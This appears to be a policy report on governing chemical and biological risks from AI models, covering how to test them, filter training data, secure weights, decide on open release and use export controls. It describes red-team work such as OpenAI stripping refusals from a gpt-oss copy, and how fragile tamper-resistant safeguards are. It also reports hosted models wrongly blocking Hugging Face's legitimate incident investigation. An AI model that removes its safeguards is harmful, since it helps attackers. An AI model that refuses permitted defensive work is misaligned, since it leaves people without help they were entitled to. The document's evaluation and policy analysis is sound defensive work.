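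To test a model that takes biological sequences as input, a tester can have the model predict laboratory results that were not in its training data, then compare the predictions with the measurements. Conversation-based red-teaming makes little sense for such a model. Testing a design model takes longer because a laboratory has to make some of its designs and see whether they work. Both kinds of test have to happen before a developer publishes a model's weights.

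Testers can now use the same methods on general-purpose models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models matched or beat specialised ones on most of the computer-based protein tasks. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, although specialised models had helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. These were OpenAI's own tests of useful abilities, but they show that biology tests for chatbots should now include design tasks as well as questions.

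SecureBio also tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone. The version without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, beating the published performance in some cases. An office assessing a biological tool should therefore ask how easily an agent could reproduce it, since a detailed paper may reveal much of what the developer hoped to protect by withholding the weights.

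The most direct way to test whether a biological model is dangerous would be to ask it for harmful changes to a pathogen and check them in a laboratory. A successful test would produce the information that oversight is supposed to keep from attackers, and perhaps a dangerous organism as well. Testing with a harmless substitute, such as a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), is safer, but success there is only weak evidence that the model would succeed with a human virus. For most models, an oversight office should accept that uncertainty and use substitutes. If the results are worrying, it can restrict the model without testing it on a dangerous pathogen.

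## Controls on training

Before a model exists, a regulator can restrict its training data, or require the developer to give notice of the training run or get permission for it. The regulator can also require the developer to protect the weights from theft, starting before training finishes. Weight security is the easiest of these controls to justify because it places almost no burden on legitimate users. Leaving out dangerous data has the best experimental evidence behind it, but it fails once somebody has both the weights and the missing data. A general licence for training runs is the hardest to defend because the regulator would have to judge a model before anyone knew what it could do.

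### Sorting pathogen data by risk

Training a specialised biological model takes fairly modest computing power, and the code is often free, but measuring how a virus behaves takes money, equipment and skilled people. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that controlling data may be one of the most effective ways to stop dangerous biological abilities from spreading. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what a model could probably learn from it.

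| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the levels below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Which species a virus can infect, and how it survives or avoids detection, for families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
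| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or escape immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, inside the same kind of environment |

At the lower levels, the provider mostly watches for unusual behaviour, such as a researcher downloading a lot of data a week before leaving a job. From BDL-3 up, the data stay in a trusted research environment. Scientists send in their code, and only checked results come out. If someone trains a model there on highly hazardous data, the weights have to stay inside too. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way, but that work is much less demanding than training a large AI model.

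An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The deadline is meant to prevent delays like those at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues want the Board to be independent of the NIH because an agency that funds research is not neutral about its risks. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

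Political support so far is for the general idea. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, but they did so before this scheme existed. One of the scheme's designers, Pannu (2025), asked Congress to have the White House's science office formalise a framework for data controls. Using that office would probably be quicker than creating a new board, though less independent.

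The scheme covers only newly created data. This is realistic, because nobody can recall data already in public archives, but it makes BDL-1 the weakest level. Downloading the genome of a newly found virus would require a login, while the genomes of its close relatives would remain freely available. BDL-3 and BDL-4 are more likely to work because many of the measurements they cover don't exist yet.

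The ranking also rests on the assumption that a virus's sequence reveals little about traits such as how easily it spreads, which would make laboratory measurements the data that most need guarding. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if models get much better at this. An office should still start with the top two levels, where a restriction affects few researchers and the data are hardest to replace. It should also adopt the proposal's exemption for pathogens causing a major outbreak, because health agencies then need to share data immediately.

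### What leaving out viruses did to Evo 2

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, though no rule required them to. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the developers, told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2026). In the same article, the biosecurity researcher Moritz Hanke praised the decision and noted that developers get no guidance on what to leave out.

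Because of the exclusion, Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses, and when testers tried to make it produce proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random", according to ScienceBlog. But other researchers later restored part of the missing ability, as Chan and colleagues report.

There is no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, so nobody knows how well it would have performed with the missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a different kind of model, the protein model ESM-2. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained versions with and without viral proteins at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

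One test asked the models to predict which mutations would help or harm a protein. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the predicted order matches the laboratory results and 0 means the two are unrelated. On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest without filtering, but only 0.071 higher with it, so filtering removed almost two thirds of the benefit of a larger model. On other proteins, the largest model scored about 0.23 higher than the smallest with or without filtering.

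In models with 650 million parameters, a narrow filter also had much of the effect of the broadest one. Removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the data, while the broadest filter took out 4.8%, over 40 times as much. The broadest filter increased the models' error on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times as much as the narrow one. A developer could start with the narrow filter and lose very little data.

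The results have some weaknesses. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and a single family of viruses accounted for most of the effect. ESM-2 is also worse at viral proteins than some other protein models. A lower test score doesn't correspond to a known reduction in risk. Anyone who had the missing data could undo the filtering with few resources, though larger models required more.

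Removing some virus families from the training data mostly hurt predictions about those families, and models had trouble making up for the loss by learning from others. This is the most encouraging finding for BDLs, because it means that controlling a well-chosen set of data could matter even if the rest stayed open. But ESM-2 learns only from sequences. If leaving sequences out makes it worse at predicting mutations, then sequences contain some of the information that, under the BDL ranking, should be mainly in laboratory measurements.

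Filtering also limits a model's usefulness in medicine. Chan and colleagues note that during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. A model without knowledge of viruses can't help with this. Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible compromise, in which a developer confines the dangerous knowledge to one part of the model during training and can then remove it. Trusted users would get the complete model and everyone else the reduced one.

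### Filtering the text that chatbots learn from

A language model's training text contains far more than biology, so a filter has to find a small amount of dangerous material among hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that did this with less than 1% of the computation used for training. A program first searched for words associated with biological threats and passed more than 90% of documents without further checks. In one version, a small AI model then read some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

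The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. It tested them with multiple-choice questions about topics related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The team had to clean up the questions first, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a stricter version, in which the models could not compare the answers, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

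The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, though O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount in absolute terms. The models also did not regain the missing knowledge when the team fine-tuned them on unrelated text, as an ordinary business might. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the main obstacle for an attacker, and point out that building the harmless question sets and texts used in this field cost more than $200,000. Bloomfield and colleagues rely on the same premise, which O'Brien and colleagues apply to text.

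Better filters can't stop a model from using information it is given after training. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models used it well, so a chatbot with web search could find and use some of what its developer left out. The researchers suggest that such a chatbot would add little, because people can search for themselves. That is too optimistic, because novices with only the internet did badly in Zhang and colleagues' study.

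The same limit can be useful on a hosted model. The provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a restricted library only for approved biologists, without needing a separate model for them.

Newer experiments suggest that filtering training data works better as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. When they removed only words and phrases, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam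 questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

*DETER* (2026) finds that training a model against the unwanted subject has a longer-lasting effect than filtering, although the resistance is still small in absolute terms.

All these models are small next to a leading chatbot. By the formula given earlier for training compute, each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than one four-thousandth of California's limit. A model the size of a leading chatbot could perhaps work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, and these experiments can't rule that out. Chemistry and radiological weapons need their own tests, since this evidence comes from biology and medicine.

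Several developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filter worked. An office could require this explanation without asking developers to publish the removed text. It should treat filtering as a useful extra safeguard for any model that crosses its trigger, but well short of proof that the model is safe to publish.

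### Notice, registration and licensing

Data controls affect what a model learns. The next group of controls determines whether the government knows about a training run in advance and whether it can stop one.

The lightest control is notice, where a developer tells the government that it plans a large training run and then goes ahead. Belfield suggests adding requirements in stages. The developer would later have to submit a risk assessment before training, covering the abilities it expects the model to have, its own security and its plans for testing. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A run that broke the rules would have to stop, and companies that refused to take part would lose access to the most advanced chips.

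Registration creates a permanent record of each model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report a model's size, the computation and type of data used to train it, the security around it and the results of any tests. They would update the record twice a year. Developers that failed to register would be fined a share of their turnover, and businesses would be allowed to use only registered models. The scheme leaves out licences and compulsory safety standards to keep the burden low.

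A registry like this would give an office a list of who is responsible for what, which it needs for almost everything else. But the registry has two gaps for CBRN risk. Developers would register a model after training it and before deploying it, when someone could already have stolen the weights. The registry would also cover only the next generation of frontier models, not specialised biological models.

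McKernon and colleagues compare their proposed AI registry with the US Federal Select Agent Program, which registers organisations that handle certain dangerous biological materials. That program also inspects the organisations and requires background checks on key staff. An AI registry without any checks would depend entirely on honest reporting, so it would be weaker than the comparison suggests.

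Both gaps are easy to narrow. An office could ask developers to submit a short form before any training run, however small, that uses data from the upper BDLs, and before general-purpose runs above the compute threshold. The form would list the data, the purpose and the security arrangements, and would take a competent team perhaps a day to complete. The office would have to guard these records well, because thieves would want a list of the most dangerous models and their locations.

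Of these measures, only a licence could stop a dangerous model from being created. Belfield argues that licensing would add little work, because companies already plan and check expensive training runs carefully. But he also argues for compute thresholds on the grounds that people often learn what a model can do only after training it. A regulator deciding on a licence would have the same problem, so it would either approve nearly everything or delay products with millions of harmless uses because of a guess about one harmful use.

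Licensing could also protect the biggest developers from competition, since they can afford lawyers and can wait for approval. Withholding chips would not restrict biological models, because they need so few.

The case for requiring permission to train a model is much stronger when the dangerous data is known in advance. A team that wants to train on measurements of how a potential pandemic virus escapes immunity can say so before it starts, and a reviewer can judge the request without predicting what a new chatbot will be able to do. BDL-3 already requires approval for each use of the data. This amounts to a licence that only a small number of training runs need.

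### Promises to pause

Some developers have promised to pause further training or release if a model becomes dangerous before they have adequate safeguards. This conditional pause has an advantage over a licence because it depends on test results from a real model. It also gives developers a reason to build the safeguards early, since delays would hold up their next product.

A pledge to pause development is weak because a company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to rivals that don't. Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

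There is some logic to promising a pause only when a company has a significant lead. If several companies have equally capable models, a pause by the most careful one does little to keep dangerous help from an attacker, and may leave the market to companies with worse safeguards. But leading developers are usually close together, so the promise will rarely apply. An outsider would also find it hard to show that a company had broken it, because "significant" is so vague.

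An office should not count a voluntary pause as a safeguard. A legal duty to pause would work better because it would also bind rivals, at least within one country. The law should specify the test result that triggers the pause and the safeguards required to end it.

Pausing a model's release usually makes more sense than pausing its training when the concern is CBRN misuse. A model on its developer's machines can't help a terrorist unless somebody steals it or an employee misuses it. The best reason to halt training is that the developer can't protect the weights it is about to produce.

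### Protecting the weights from theft

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the provider loses control of that copy, just as it would if it had published the weights. Filtering the training data is one of the few protections that would still apply to the stolen copy, which is a good reason to filter the data for hosted models too.

RAND grades protection on a five-level scale, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the world's most capable cyber organisations, mainly state ones, and SL5 is meant to withstand their top-priority operations.

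In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached SL3. That assessment is two years old and may well be out of date, but outsiders can't easily tell because companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security private. An office should have the right to send in inspectors, who could confirm a developer's security level without publishing how the developer reached it.

The right level depends on who would benefit from the theft. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower capability thresholds concern help for people with basic training. These people are unlikely to break into an AI company, but they might get the weights from a criminal who did or an employee who leaked them, so SL3 is a sensible minimum for any hosted model that reaches the lower threshold. The higher thresholds concern help for experts, which a state weapons programme could use, so a model that reaches one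 should have SL4 or SL5. Belfield expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies to reach those levels.

Strict security slows a developer's own researchers and can make outside testing harder. Test versions without safeguards need at least as much protection as the public model, because a thief would not have to remove any safeguards. The developer can let testers use these versions on its own servers without sending out the weights.

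Few university laboratories could meet SL3. For most biological models this doesn't matter, since they are harmless and their developers publish the weights. For the few trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data, a shared trusted research environment could hold the weights as well as the data. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building one, with users' fees helping to cover the running costs.

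## Deciding whether weights may be released

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them, and the copies spread fast. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, and in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Testing has to come before release because a developer can't correct a mistaken release, while a model withheld by mistake can still be published a month later.

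Before release, an office should expect the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, compare it with models people can already download, choose a form of release, and prepare for altered versions. For most models these steps should end in full release, because withholding a model that only matches those already public achieves little. Withholding the first model to reach a higher capability threshold, however, could delay access to that capability by several months.

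Few developers of open-weight models test them properly. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices they checked, and most met none. British and American government bodies have acknowledged that restricting open release is one of the strongest safeguards, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

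### Testing the model an attacker would have

Checking whether an open-weight model refuses dangerous questions is nearly useless, because anyone who downloads the model can alter it. Auditors have to test the most dangerous version that someone could realistically make. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that this testing requires full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, which is more than most outside testers of hosted models get.

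OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company played the part of an attacker who had AI expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have built a comparable model from scratch. The team made one copy of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused requests, and another that it also trained to perform as well as possible in biology, with access to the web. It published neither copy.

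The team compared the biology version of gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model whose refusals the team had also removed, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the biology version was one point ahead of o3 on one and behind on the other three. On a further set of tests from SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with web access. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but usually by a small margin. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

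Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public but would not significantly advance it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the altered model did not reach the company's High threshold.

OpenAI did not alter the rival open-weight models in its study, so it probably underestimated what people could already do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But it used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and it did not restore the documents on dangerous biology that it had filtered out, so a patient attacker might get more from gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Some of the differences between models were also smaller than the margin of error.

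The weakest part of the argument is the inference that gpt-oss was below the High threshold because it was weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. The altered gpt-oss was not much weaker than o3, and on SecureBio's tests it was hardly weaker at all. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it belonged there. The company was therefore more cautious about a hosted model, which it could have withdrawn, than about an open one, which it could not. An irreversible release calls for the stricter standard, so an office should require a clear margin below the threshold.

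Even so, OpenAI did much more than most of its competitors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models described no tests of altered versions.

### Comparing it with what people can already download

A developer's next step is to estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the new model adds to what existing tools allow. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding this one's weights does not reduce the risk. The comparison should be with other downloadable models rather than hosted ones, because a hosted model's provider can tighten the safeguards or shut it down, while a published model will still be available in ten years.

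By 2026, the baseline set by open-weight models was already high. Guerra's team at RAND tested a few of these models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team could also remove the models' safeguards cheaply, so these capabilities are available without safeguards too. Guerra did not name the models or give scores in her interview about the study, so an office that wants to use the results as a baseline should ask RAND for those details.

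Marginal risk, used alone, can miss risk that builds up over several releases, a flaw that OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids. Suppose four releases in a row each raise the score of the best downloadable model by two points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Each release looks negligible next to the one before, but together they add eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues warn that open releases could cross a dangerous threshold in this way.

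An office that compares each new model with its predecessor can also set an absolute ceiling on capability. A model whose altered version crosses the ceiling should stay closed, even if it is only slightly better than its predecessor. Sometimes one model will be public and a nearly identical one banned, and developers will complain that the rule is arbitrary. Any fixed limit has that problem, but without one, the permitted level of capability rises every time somebody releases a better model.

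### How long withholding a model delays access

Withholding a model protects the public only until another developer publishes something as good. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. The group's earlier estimate was three months. From this lag, the delay gained by keeping one model closed is roughly

delay = L − t

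where L is the lag of open models in months and t is the number of months since a closed model first reached the same ability. If the developer of the world's best model keeps its weights closed, others get a downloadable equivalent about four months later. If an open-weight developer reaches the same level three months after the leader and then decides not to publish, the delay is about one month. For a model no better than what is already public, the delay is zero.

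The formula assumes that other developers will keep releasing weights. If all the leading open-weight developers withheld weights at the same threshold, the delay could last much longer, so a rule that binds several developers is worth more than one company's restraint.

Four months is long enough to warn the companies that screen DNA orders and let them test their systems against the new model, but too short to organise and run a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which takes more than a year.

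The general index may be a poor guide to biology, because the lag varies between fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for a test of spatial reasoning based on furniture assembly. NIST tested Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, on a simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

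The gpt-oss study provides a rough check on how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August, and an altered gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. The lag was therefore about four months, the same as on the general index. But OpenAI made both models and had the expertise and data to close the gap quickly. A competitor might need longer, especially if it had to collect its own biological data. Specialised biological models may have no lag at all, because many of the best are open from the start.

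The lag also gives a rough idea of whether open models have already passed the lower thresholds. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025. Open models would have matched it by November 2025 if the lag was four months, or by February 2026 if it was seven. This estimate relies on averages, and OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution. But the estimate fits what Guerra's team found, and it suggests that keeping another model at that level closed would now achieve very little. Release decisions now matter most for models near the higher thresholds, which would help experts or replace them.

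### Safeguards that stay in the weights

The argument over release would be much easier to settle if developers could build safeguards that nobody could remove. Filters check a hosted model's requests and answers, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling such filters trivial. That leaves only protections inside the weights. Such a protection is called tamper-resistant if it is designed to survive attempts to alter the model.

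The research so far gives little reason to rely on these safeguards. The November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that current safeguards typically fail when testers try the full range of ways to alter a model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the training data holds up better than most safeguards, but it fails against someone who has the missing data. The filtering also has to be thorough. When OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, the model did no worse in biology than a comparable one trained without that reduction.

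It is also hard to tell which safeguards are improving, because researchers have used such different tests that their results often can't be compared. *TamperBench* (2026) tried to fix this by putting 21 open-weight models through a common set of tests. Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will ever achieve real tamper resistance, and that closed models have the problem too. She is right about closed models, but when someone finds a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the provider can repair them for every user, while the old version of a published model stays in circulation.

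An office should therefore assess an open-weight model as if its safeguards did not exist. It could make an exception if independent testers with a realistic budget tried to remove a safeguard and failed, though this would show only that the safeguard withstood the methods known at the time.

### Choosing a form of release

A developer has more choices than publishing everything or nothing.

| Form of release | Who gets what | What the developer can still change | When it makes sense |
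| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | Anyone can download the complete model | Nothing in the copies already downloaded | The altered model is clearly below the ceiling |
| Staged release | Hosted users first, then checked institutions with secure computers, then the public | Access, until the last stage | The tests leave real doubt that a few months could reduce |
| Weaker version | The public gets a smaller or filtered model; the full one stays hosted | The hosted model only | The dangerous ability is separable from most of the useful ones |
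| No release | Everyone uses the developer's servers | Everything | The altered model crosses the ceiling |

Staged release is the best choice in doubtful cases because the developer can learn from how people use the hosted model. For example, Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. If those people had run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer would probably never have known.

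Staged release only works if the later stages are conditional. A company that has announced a publication date will find it hard to stop, whatever it discovers, so it should say beforehand which results would lead it to withhold the weights. In the middle stage, every institution that holds the weights is another place they can leak from, so each needs the same level of security as the developer. Many researchers can do their work on the developer's servers without holding a copy.

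Releasing a weaker version gives the public many of the benefits at lower risk. OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss, publishing a model somewhat less capable than its best and keeping the stronger ones on its own servers. A released model may become more capable as people develop better training methods and better tools to connect to it, so it should be well below the ceiling on the day of release.

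Keeping weights closed also has drawbacks. The Singapore Consensus accepts that some models would be too dangerous to publish even with safeguards, but says that keeping others closed could significantly hinder open science or concentrate a lot of power. If a university can't afford to host its model, a decision not to publish the weights could leave nobody else able to use it unless a shared research environment hosts it.

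### Preparing for altered versions

After publication, people will fine-tune the model, connect it to other software and combine it with other models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends that developers consider the range of likely versions, not just the one they publish. Most will be harmless, such as a model adapted to a new language or to a company's documents.

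A published model may also have abilities that nobody has yet drawn out, which researchers call a capability overhang. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says these overhangs are not well understood for open-weight models. A release test is therefore out of date as soon as somebody invents a better way of using the model. Developers should repeat the biology tests on their most capable published models at least once a year, and whenever tools improve greatly. They can't recall a model that fails these tests, but they can warn governments and DNA suppliers, and an office can consider the new result when the next model comes up for release.

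Sites that host models can also require uploaders to name the model they started from, and can take down versions advertised for making weapons. Takedowns make dangerous versions harder to find for the novices who would depend on them most, though a determined person could still get a copy elsewhere. An office could not and need not inspect all 200,000 models on Hugging Face. It should concentrate on the few base models near the ceiling and on whatever people build from them.

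### Export controls on weights

Governments can also require a licence before weights leave the country. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The framework did not cover weights that a developer had already published. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

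The same administration went further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented because it applied export controls both to the models and to access to them. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

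As Anthropic described them, the grounds concerned cybersecurity, not CBRN weapons. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, so outsiders could not check either side's account. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal authority and questioned what the action meant for other AI developers.

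On 26 June the department dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations because it had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It later withdrew all controls on both models, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced and Anthropic confirmed in statements quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the partial release as the beginning of government control over when frontier models come out. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

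The episode shows that a government can restrict a hosted model within hours and then lift the restriction. Neither would have been possible if Anthropic had published the weights. To control open release, a licensing rule has to apply before publication, and developers need to know in advance which test results would require a licence. A secret letter sent after launch meets neither requirement. In this case, it also cut off many legitimate users, including allies who relied on the models for cyber defence.

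An export rule also binds only developers within one country's legal reach. Chinese companies make several of the strongest open-weight models, including Kimi K3, and don't need an American licence to publish them. When the leading model is American, a US rule could still delay access by up to about four months, as measured on the general index. Extending the delay would require an agreement with China on which CBRN test results should keep a model closed.

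## Weighing openness against security

A rule that keeps weights closed also denies them to people who have no interest in weapons. For most models, that loss is larger than the risk, because the model gives little help with a weapon or no more than models people can already download. The decision is harder for the first open-weight model to approach a higher capability threshold, because it depends on how much the release raises the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

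### What open weights make possible

Scientists who study how a model works internally need its weights, which providers of hosted models don't share. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used one. A downloaded copy stays the same for as long as someone keeps it. But some research needs more than the weights. To find out where a model's bias comes from, for example, researchers also need its training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't publish.

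Open weights also help people who can't send their data to anyone else. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines, so patients' records stay on site. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis and regulated work among the legitimate professional uses of open models.

The economic benefits are plausible but poorly measured. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in rented computing, which companies avoid spending by downloading the models. They also found the overall size of the benefits "largely undocumented" and thought open models were unlikely to weaken a few companies' control of chips and computing. *Beyond the Binary* cites estimates for open-source software and open science rather than for AI weights. Open-source software may eventually add about 2.2% to national incomes, and open science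 adds an estimated €65–95 billion a year to the EU's. The report also cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, but that count doesn't show how many were useful or needed open weights. For biology, the best available number is probably Epoch AI's count of 58 models built on the open protein model ESM-2.

One good recent example shows open weights helping defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. According to CBS News, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading hosted models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. The Indian Express reports that the company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. This was a computer security incident, and biological defence works differently.

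### What closure costs smaller laboratories and poorer countries

The provider of a hosted model decides who may use it and at what price. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that open weights can help in places with unreliable internet and for languages that commercial developers have little reason to support. A local team that has the weights can adapt a model to its own language and run it offline.

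Foreign users of hosted models also depend on another country's government for access. After the US export order of June 2026, users everywhere lost two Anthropic models overnight. A laboratory in Nairobi or Lima with a downloaded model could have kept using it.

Nobody seems to have quantified these losses. If a rule covers only the few most capable models, the losses are probably smaller than the general case for openness suggests. The framework notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a small university often couldn't use them even if it had the weights. It could still use smaller models, which are well below any sensible ceiling. The exception is a university that would have used the largest model through a cheap local hosting company. Subsidized access to a hosted model might replace much of what it lost.

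Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, wrote the framework with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework calls for more cautious testing triggers for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add protection after release. Z.AI's reputation comes from its open models, so this recommendation goes against its own interest.

### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor and 24 colleagues proposed the most widely used method for judging the risk an open model adds. Some of them worked for Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which all have an interest in open release, but the method itself is neutral. It adapts threat modelling from computer security into six steps. They applied it to seven earlier studies to show what was missing from the debate, including a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues on whether open weights would give many people access to pandemic agents.

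| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Evidence by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | Clear | Testers now separate help for novices from help for experts |
| 2. Existing risk | How likely the attack is without open models | Missing | No measured rate |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stands in the attacker's way | Partial | Controls on materials; screening of DNA orders |
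| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add to the internet and to closed models | Missing | Large gains on computer tasks, no clear gain in the laboratory |
| 5. New defences | How easily society could respond to the added risk | Missing | Screening can improve fairly quickly; vaccines take far longer |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | Missing | Trials report margins of error; the number of attempts is still a guess |

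The fourth step matters most. An analyst who finds that a model gives accurate information about a pathogen can assess marginal risk only by comparing that information with what people can get from a search engine and from hosted models, including by getting around the hosted models' safeguards.

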